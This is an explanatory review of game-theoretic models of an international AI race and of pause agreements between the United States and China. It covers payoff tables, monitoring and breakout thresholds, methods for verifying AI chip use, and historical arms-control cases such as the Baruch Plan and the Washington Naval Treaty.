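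### Luck and hostile followers

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Each country's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores and on decisiveness, their term for how reliably the better score wins. If one country's score is 0.2 higher, their formula gives it a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when decisiveness is 20. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

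This changes the result about information. Countries that learn they are close in capability cut safety sharply, but those that learn they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the race is highly decisive, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each country know only its own. Otherwise, the reduced competition outweighs the cuts to safety, and openness makes the race safer.

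How decisive the AI race is depends on how AI advances. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when success requires searching through many untried ideas. If more computing power and familiar methods are enough to reach superintelligence, the race is probably decisive, and knowing that the gap is small is dangerous, but a small lead matters less if superintelligence requires an unexpected breakthrough.

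Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because the United States did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. This example supports openness in one kind of case, where the rival is much further behind than the leader fears.

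A wide gap is not always safer, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a technology before learning to control it, finds that a follower will hold off using a risky technology until it has caught up if it is weak or only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A very hostile rival that is far behind may gamble because it sees little hope in being cautious. The models differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind, but they show much more consistently that hostility is dangerous. Governments can also change hostility more easily than they can choose the gap.

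### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

In the popular version of the argument for racing, everyone would like to stop, but nobody can, because someone worse would build AGI instead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects this argument in its title. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when the reasoning holds in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their RAND report models two identical countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. An accelerated program produces a more dangerous AGI.

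The dilemma arises when being first is worth much more than being second. Accelerating gives a country a better chance of being first if its rival keeps to the baseline pace, and prevents the rival from pulling ahead if the rival accelerates too. As long as the better chance of being first is worth more than the added danger, accelerating is the better choice in both cases. Since the countries are identical, both accelerate, and they end up with the same chances as before and a more dangerous AGI.

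Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the first-mover advantage. The countries may still race, but only because each expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), similarly reports that dangers such as misuse and loss of control, taken together, could create conditions for cooperation.

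This dilemma therefore depends on a belief that the extra danger from racing is small compared with the prize. It also depends on the model's assumption that one country always builds AGI, which rules out a joint halt and leaves a slower program as the only cautious option. The model also assumes that the countries agree about the benefits and dangers, but the American and Chinese governments may not.

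### If racing could destroy both sides

The main reply is that the danger is not small. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by supporters of a race: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. They argue that racing is a bad choice under these assumptions.

The rival may attack before the project is finished, as described above. Loss of control also becomes more likely, because only a very rapid jump in capability would give one state a decisive advantage, and a rapid jump leaves little time to develop safeguards. Losing control would also do more harm, because the system would by definition be able to defeat the world's strongest armed forces. Even if a government avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own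 country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

If both governments see this, they are in a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint alone 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same, so even quite unreliable verification could be enough.

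The 11% follows from their choice of payoffs, though, and they chose payoffs that make racing alone almost worthless. Roussel and colleagues leave the cost of losing control open, which makes it possible to ask how much fear a pause requires. In their model a racing country accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If the winner takes everything, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. Their formulas, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology, give these stable outcomes for a level race and for one in which the leader would win 95% of the time if both countries made the same choice:

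| Feared cost, C | Level race | Leader well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A mutual pause becomes stable in a level race when the harm from catastrophe is about 1.6 times the winner's benefit, but the harm must reach about 3.9 times that benefit when the leader is well ahead. For a pause to hold in a level race, a government must consider catastrophe worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the amount by which it considers victory better than defeat. If it considers catastrophe no worse than defeat, as in the original precipice model with full enmity, it will race. Smaller stakes make a pause easier to sustain. If the loser of a race that ends safely keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the harm required in a level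 race falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 times that benefit.

This gives the even-costs argument some support, but for a different reason. In the Roussel model, the follower refuses to pause when the gap is wide. The leader keeps its excellent chance of winning even if both pause, so it loses little by pausing, while the follower's best hope is to race while the leader is cautious. In a level race, restraint depends on trust. At a feared cost of 3, both mutual restraint and mutual racing are stable, and a government should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will too. That is far more trust than Katzke and Futerman's payoffs require.

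These numbers come from a preprint that models the two countries as choosing only once, so the direction of the results is more useful than the exact thresholds. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both governments agree on how much harm a catastrophe would do. In practice, each acts on its own belief. If Beijing feared extinction and Washington thought the danger exaggerated, China would be in a stag hunt and the United States in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so China would be right to distrust an American promise to pause.

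Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and government actions such as the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. But the government actions they list all date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues write that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend, and expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Growing public fear does not yet amount to the shared belief that a stag hunt needs.

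Katzke and Futerman's reply is also limited, because it is aimed at people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden military dominance. A government that expects gradual gains from AI can still want to stay ahead in chips, models and weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which they think inspectors could recognize from their enormous data centers. This is optimistic, because companies train and sell general-purpose models in the same kind of data center, and a superintelligence project might look like ordinary business until late in its development.

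### Why a dangerous race can still end in a treaty

The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Abraham describe what rivals do when nobody can hold them to an agreement. They do not show that a treaty is impossible, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium.

The original precipice model can show what such an agreement would be worth. With half enmity and a narrow lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if there is no agreement, so the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. If both commit to complete safety, the leader still wins, but the outcome is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. With a wide lead of 0.8, the leader already chooses complete safety, so an agreement adds nothing. The two sides therefore have more to gain from an agreement in the more dangerous race.

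With full enmity, the follower gains nothing from an agreement, because it values a rival's safe victory at 0, the same as a disaster. It would need a side payment to sign. Hostility can therefore block an agreement even when the danger is obvious to everyone.

Cheating is the other obstacle. In the half-enmity case, a follower that secretly lowered its safety from 1 to just below 0.8 would win the race and raise its expected result from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The agreement would hold only if the leader could detect the cut in time to respond, or if the follower expected a penalty larger than the 0.3 it stood to gain.

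## Models of when an agreement can hold

Inspections deter cheating only if they work fast enough, and governments will accept them only if the agreement's benefits outweigh the inspections' drawbacks. The economist Li Gan combines these two requirements in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of two rivals that agree to a pause. The pause is meant to last 36 months and begins once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, at which point the leader is six months ahead.

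Either country might attempt a breakout, secretly resuming capability research to gain a decisive advantage. The response window is the time the other country has to detect and counter it. In the model, this window shrinks as the pause goes on and is shorter when the two countries are more alike.

### The temptation to cheat and the price of inspection

Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

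| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that sole strategic control of advanced AI is worth another 4. In a contested race or under an agreement, each country expects half of that control, worth 2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while breaking out as the other keeps pausing is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each gets 1.0.

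Inspections make a breakout risky. If inspectors find it within the response window, the other country restarts its own program and both countries' payoffs fall back to 1.0. If they don't, the country that cheated gets 3.2. Complying yields 2.5, so a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating worth no more than complying, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5.

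The model measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce against a cheat. If the response window lasts w months, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, the countries need

m ≥ 0.383 / w

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5. With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month will do, which means that inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a cheat. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Deterrence of this kind is thin, though. If a government cheated anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time.

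Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Before that loss, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. When the two countries gain different amounts from cooperation, the one that gains less sets this limit, because it can refuse to sign.

That limit expresses the even-costs argument formally. If the joint gain of 3 were split 2 to 1 instead of evenly, the country with the smaller share would pay for only 0.037 findings a month. An agreement that needed more would fail, even though its total value had not changed. The country with the larger share could prevent this by paying part of the other's inspection costs, but the model does not include side payments.

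As in Roussel and colleagues' model, though, the follower is the reluctant party. A strong leader gains more from a pause because it has a larger advantage to preserve.

An agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than both countries will pay for:

0.383 / w ≤ 0.056, so w ≥ 6.89 months

Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window. If a country would have less time than that to respond to a breakout, the burden of adequate inspections outweighs the value of the agreement.

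### Why the pause runs out of time

During the pause, neither country's AI becomes more capable, but both keep acquiring chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. Since four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, research capacity doubles every year. As long as both countries comply, they use the extra chips to serve customers and do safety research. A government that cheats can switch them to capability research, so the later a breakout starts, the faster it moves.

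The follower's response window is the time it would need to catch up with a halted leader. This starts at 12 months, twice the six-month lag, because the follower draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to borrow as it gets closer. Gan calculates how the window shrinks:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of agreement after paying for monitoring |
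|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The agreement stops being sustainable at month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months.

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, and the countries cannot reach an agreement.

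Slow decisions also make the last workable date earlier. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, that date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. A treaty that set one fixed deadline for detection would also go wrong, because inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would be in time for a breakout at the start of the pause but too late for one that began in month 12.

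The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the baseline agreement lasts. In the model, this would require much cheaper monitoring than the baseline assumes, or some way to slow the growth of computing power. If each country's stock of chips stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop falling and the agreement would have no end date. Several proposed treaties would cap chip production, though this would hurt every business that uses the chips.

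### What happens when the rivals are more alike

The baseline follower is weak. Its own research runs at 0.13 of the leader's speed, which is what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. Gan raises that speed in steps, keeping the lag at six months and reducing what the follower borrows from the leader, so that it still keeps pace when the pause begins:

| Follower's own research (leader = 1) | Share of progress from leader's ideas | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
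|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 1.00 (equal computing power) | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

The capability lag is the same in every row, so the lag reported in headlines is little help in judging whether a pause could hold. A follower slows down as it catches up only if it depends on borrowed ideas.

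The baseline may overstate the prospects of a real agreement. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China. Under the model's assumption about research speed, that would put China at about 0.25, close to the row in which the agreement ends at month 8.0. But national totals are only a rough guide, and Chinese researchers may get more or less out of each chip than American ones.

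A longer lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in computing power. If the follower borrows nothing, an agreement can start only when the capability lead is at least 11.6 months over a follower with equal computing power, 7.3 months over one with half as much, and 4.9 months over one with a quarter.

If the countries are level in capability as well, a cheat moves ahead at once and there is no gap to close. What matters then is how long a lead must be before it is decisive. Call this D, in months of full-speed progress. With the baseline payoffs, Gan's formula for the last month in which an agreement can hold becomes

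12 × log₂ [(2^(D/12) − 1) / (2^(6.89/12) − 1)]

In the model, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive. If a decisive lead is nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months, until month 12.4. If it is 18 months, the time AI takes in the model to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing experts in every field, the agreement lasts until month 22.8. Equally matched rivals can therefore sustain a pause if small leads don't matter much. Goldstein and Salib made the same assumption when they argued for a truce in a close race.

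The agreement's length also depends on the share of control the leader expects from a contested race. The baseline gives each country half. If the leader expected 55%, the agreement would end at month 10.8, and at 60% it would end at month 2.9. At 45%, it would last until month 25.7.

Most of this effect comes from the follower's stronger temptation to attempt a breakout. When the leader's share rises to 55%, the follower's gain from cooperating falls only from 1.5 to 1.44, but the extra value of a successful breakout rises from 0.7 to 0.88, because the follower has less to lose by upsetting the existing balance.

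An agreement lasts longest with equal shares when both countries have equally long response windows. In the baseline, the follower's window soon becomes shorter, so an agreement lasts longer if it favors the follower a little. If the follower received 1.6 of the joint gain of 3, the critical window would fall from 6.9 to about 6.1 months. The most durable terms therefore give more to whichever country is harder to deter.

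Narrowing the gap can therefore make an agreement easier to sign, because more even odds give the follower more reason to join, but harder to enforce, because there is less time to catch a cheat. Gan reports these effects separately and does not model them together. Comparing the results shows that the same narrowing of the odds can lengthen or shorten the agreement, depending on how much research capacity the follower gains. Suppose the leader begins with 60% of control and a weak follower, which gives an agreement that lasts 2.9 months. If the follower then draws level in the odds and its research rises to 0.27 of the leader's, the agreement lasts 8.0 months. If its research rises to 0.42 instead, the agreement lasts 2.5 months.

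### Ways to make it last

In Gan's simulation, a joint pause reduces risk more than a pause by the leader alone, mainly because it can last longer. Two countries racing at full speed face an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause lowers this to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. The leader cannot safely pause alone for longer than 12 months, but the two countries can do so together, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%.

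Those figures assume that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other country's program. If the other country finishes its program anyway, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%. The case for a long pause therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

The leader could gain time by widening its lead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.3. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which ideas leak from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. So tighter security at American companies might gain more time than further chip controls, at least against a follower that borrows most of its progress. But if a wider lead also improved the leader's odds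 in a race, the follower would have less reason to comply, and the leader could lose some or all of the time it gained.

Safety research can help without that drawback. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this too, the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month mutual pause falls by about a third in the simulation. Gan reduces the 10% risk in the payoffs by the same proportion, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

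Fear of catastrophe can weaken an agreement, because inspections deter cheating only if the other country would restart after discovering it. In the baseline it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But when Gan uses the simulation's own 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that discovers a breakout prefers to keep waiting, since a race would probably kill everyone. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. With a much lower risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperation that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The models in which fear of catastrophe favors restraint leave out this problem, because they have no stage at which a government must decide whether to respond to cheating.

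### How far to trust the numbers

No journal has peer-reviewed the paper, and its dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The lag, the catch-up time and the risk of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the cost of monitoring is simply an input.

In the model, a breakout succeeds and the leader loses once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore has little reason to cheat unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because its government could use that lead to disable the leader's program.

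The model also assumes, unrealistically, that inspections never raise a false alarm and require only money and labor. It leaves out Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspectors will learn military secrets. If near equals fear this more than unequal rivals do, the model overstates the chances of agreement in close races. Even where an agreement can hold, it may not, because mutual racing is also a stable outcome.

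The direction of the results is more reliable than the dates. For almost any choice of payoffs, the more computing power a potential cheater has, the less time there is to respond.

### Promises that a state cannot make binding

Gan's model belongs to a longer line of work on why rivals fail to make deals that would benefit both. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that because war destroys things of value, there is always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight because neither can bind itself to respect that division later. This commitment problem is most severe when shifts in the balance of power are large and rapid.

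For example, suppose two states, A and B, share something worth 1 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.4 a year to each, and both prefer an even split. But if A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year, A could then demand 0.72 a year and leave B with 0.28. Even if A gave B everything in the first year, B would get only 3.52 over the decade, against 4 from fighting at once. A would promise B more in later years, but B has no reason to believe it. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60%, B could expect 0.52 a year and would not need to fight.

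Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains this logic of preventive war, which fits Goldstein and Salib's warning about a country that expects its rival to leap ahead in AI. A pause could help by stopping the shift in power. Gan adds that the ability to break out of a pause keeps growing even when visible capabilities do not, so a pause without limits on chips slows the commitment problem but does not end it.

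Some researchers have looked for promises that a stronger country could keep. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a state whose AI would by default let it overpower others could write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. However, current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behavior developers intend, and other countries would need a way to check what the systems had learned. For now, this is more a research proposal than something a worried government could rely on.

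Aarne and Petrie ask which kind of agreement would least increase the first defecting country's chance of winning. They think an agreement with verification would probably keep that increase small, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead. The critical window measures much the same advantage in months.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must also choose a deal before they can enforce it, and that they rank the many possible deals differently. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating becomes less attractive because the cheater has more future cooperation to lose. But each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer. Fearon argues that this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War.

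In Gan's model, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses, so the two never bargain over terms. Real negotiators would argue about which chips to count, which laboratories to open to inspection and who pays. An agreement that fixed the two countries' positions for years would give both good reason to keep arguing, and they would presumably go on racing in the meantime. Short, renewable pauses would lower the stakes of each negotiation, but a country that cheated would have less future cooperation to lose.

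### What inspectors could detect

A 32% chance of catching a cheat within a year is not a demanding target. Whether inspectors could meet it depends on where the cheating happens. A government might misdescribe the work it declares, run undeclared work in a known data center, or build a data center that nobody knows about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of catching such violations: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They hope that each could eventually verify compliance by itself. The main options, with some others that researchers have proposed, are these:

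| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What a chip has computed, and roughly where it is | Rivals must trust the chip and whoever made it |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Needs new devices that both sides trust |
| Power and current sensors | Undeclared training on known chips | Needs an honest recording of permitted work |
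| Site inspections and cameras | Missing, moved or additional chips | Needs access to data centers |
| Satellite images | Large hidden data centers | Miss small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Depends on how well the people involved keep secrets |

Verification has progressed fastest for known chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector fitted only to data from permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors, fitted to labeled examples of training, caught as little as 43% of some kinds of disguised training.

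The test used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors watching 100,000 chips separately would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine signals from many chips or investigate only persistent patterns.

A dishonest operator could also spoil the recording of permitted work that the detector learns from. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign of a fault. Testing it on known training would not have exposed the problem, because it still caught undisguised training more than 99% of the time. Inspectors would therefore need to control the conditions under which they record.

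Network taps could provide independent evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device, still a schematic design, that captures an AI cluster's traffic so that inspectors can later compare it with what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler option, which is to limit how much data can leave a small group of chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little bandwidth, but could not exchange the much larger amount of data needed for training across many groups.

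None of these devices helps with a data center that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites need distinctive cooling equipment. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data center in its sample above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

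Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can.

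In Gan's baseline, a hidden site of that size could be enough for the follower to catch up. It does so in 12 months with research that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support, or about 17,000 chips if the leader had a million. The follower in the model also keeps learning from the leader's ideas, which might be harder for a secret project. Even so, finding hidden chips looks like a bigger obstacle to a US–China pause than monitoring declared ones.

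Tracking new chips from the factory would make them harder to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) warns that this concentration may not last. Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware control and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least developed. For example, built-in meters that count a chip's computations would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work began now, they would become common between about 2032 and 2034, in time for a pause in 2035 but not for one this decade.

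Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely more on people to verify it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Whistleblower programs and interviews also need little preparation. But inspections would open data centers to a rival, which is the drawback that Gan's model leaves out.

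## Arms control between equal and unequal rivals

Rivals have signed arms treaties both when they were nearly level and when one was well ahead. Of the four cases below, the only failure came when the gap was widest, which fits the even-costs argument. But two of the three treaties began with one side well ahead, and both required one side to give up more than the other.

| Case | Gap | Who would give up more | Could the parties catch cheating in time? | Was competition rising? | Result |
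|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly of the atomic bomb | Disputed | Only with inspectors | Yes | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Large American lead over Japan, about to grow | The United States in ships, Japan in status | Yes, without inspectors | Yes, but voters were tired of it | Fixed, unequal ceilings |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Near parity | Each gave up something different | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Unequal ceilings on launchers, equal ones on missile defenses |
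| INF Treaty, 1987 | Large Soviet lead in the missiles concerned | The Soviet Union | Only with inspectors | Yes, until the mid-1980s | Both sides down to zero |

### How inspections can block a treaty

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of verifying compliance. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals arm largely to offset each other, so both could save money by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely do so, seemingly for fear of secret cheating, when a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

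Governments refuse inspections because inspectors learn about more than compliance. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also find out how to attack the base, or how few shells it has. A workable agreement has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

In the formal model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches it. An agreement without inspectors can hold if

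δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a state's secret effort produces the new weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that its rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint benefit of the agreement, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if its rival caught and punished it, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

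Suppose δ is close to 1, λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The watching state then needs an 11% chance of detecting each attempt. If G were 60, it would need 44%. If spies and satellites can detect attempts that reliably, the two states can sign without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to admit inspectors, and a similar condition applies using the inspectors' higher chance of detection. If the first state can safely allow only enough access for a 30% chance, an agreement is possible when the required chance is 11% but not when it is 44%.

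If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible in this model, even if one side could arm very fast and the other could respond only slowly. The fast side could arm just as quickly without an agreement, so the slow side would be no worse off with one, and both would save money. Gan's critical window likewise shrinks to nothing as monitoring becomes free. A fast breakout rules out a treaty only because inspections reveal more than cheating in this model, and only because monitoring has a cost in Gan's.

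Iraq after the Gulf War is the most lopsided of Coe and Vaynman's historical examples. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and question staff in the office that had concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and captured recordings show officials discussing the danger to the regime.

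Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq's fears were only part of the problem, since it also planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended. But the gap in strength made inspections more dangerous for Iraq, because the United States was ready to use what it learned.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, under an international authority with wide powers of inspection. No country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working.

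The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs before countries agreed on controls. Neither order was safe for the side that had to move first, because Baruch's terms required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project and open its territory in return for a promise, while the Soviet terms required the United States to disarm before it could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The argument lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Baruch Plan influenced later nuclear safeguards.

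Writers disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. One explanation is that its terms favored the United States. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post from 2026, describes the American side of the bargain as a "pinky promise". Another explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any terms that denied him one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), citing the strategist Colin Gray, argues more generally that hostile governments will not limit the weapons they consider critical to their aims, and that Washington tends to overlook their violations to keep the arms control process going.

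In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

A smaller gap might have helped if unfair terms were to blame, because the United States would have had to offer better ones, but the gap hardly mattered if Stalin would have refused any terms. Events after 1949 don't settle the question. Both countries had the bomb by then and still didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, but the United States had far more weapons for much of that time.

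Inspection would have been hard to arrange in any case. In a 1951 report on disarmament proposals, which Coe and Vaynman found, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but increase the risk of exposing American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from a close look at American atomic research, and the United States to learn more about its rival's general condition because Soviet society was so closed.

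### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the American navy was well ahead of Japan's and seemed likely to extend its lead. Japan had about 55% as many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the United States and 18% of its economic output, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article. Under President Wilson's 1919 proposal, the United States would have built more than 50 first-line ships and surpassed Britain's fleet, according to a U.S. Navy history.

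In November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships for ten years. He also named the ships each should scrap, 66 in total according to the historian George Herring, quoted in Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). The American share was the largest, at about 846,000 of nearly 1.9 million tons. CIMSEC, a group that studies maritime security, points out that this share included ships American yards had already begun building.

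The official text, in the British treaty archive of the FCDO (1924), set these ceilings on the capital ships that each power could have as it replaced old ones:

| Power | Ceiling (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 10 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 10 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 6 |
| France | 175,000 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 3.3 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

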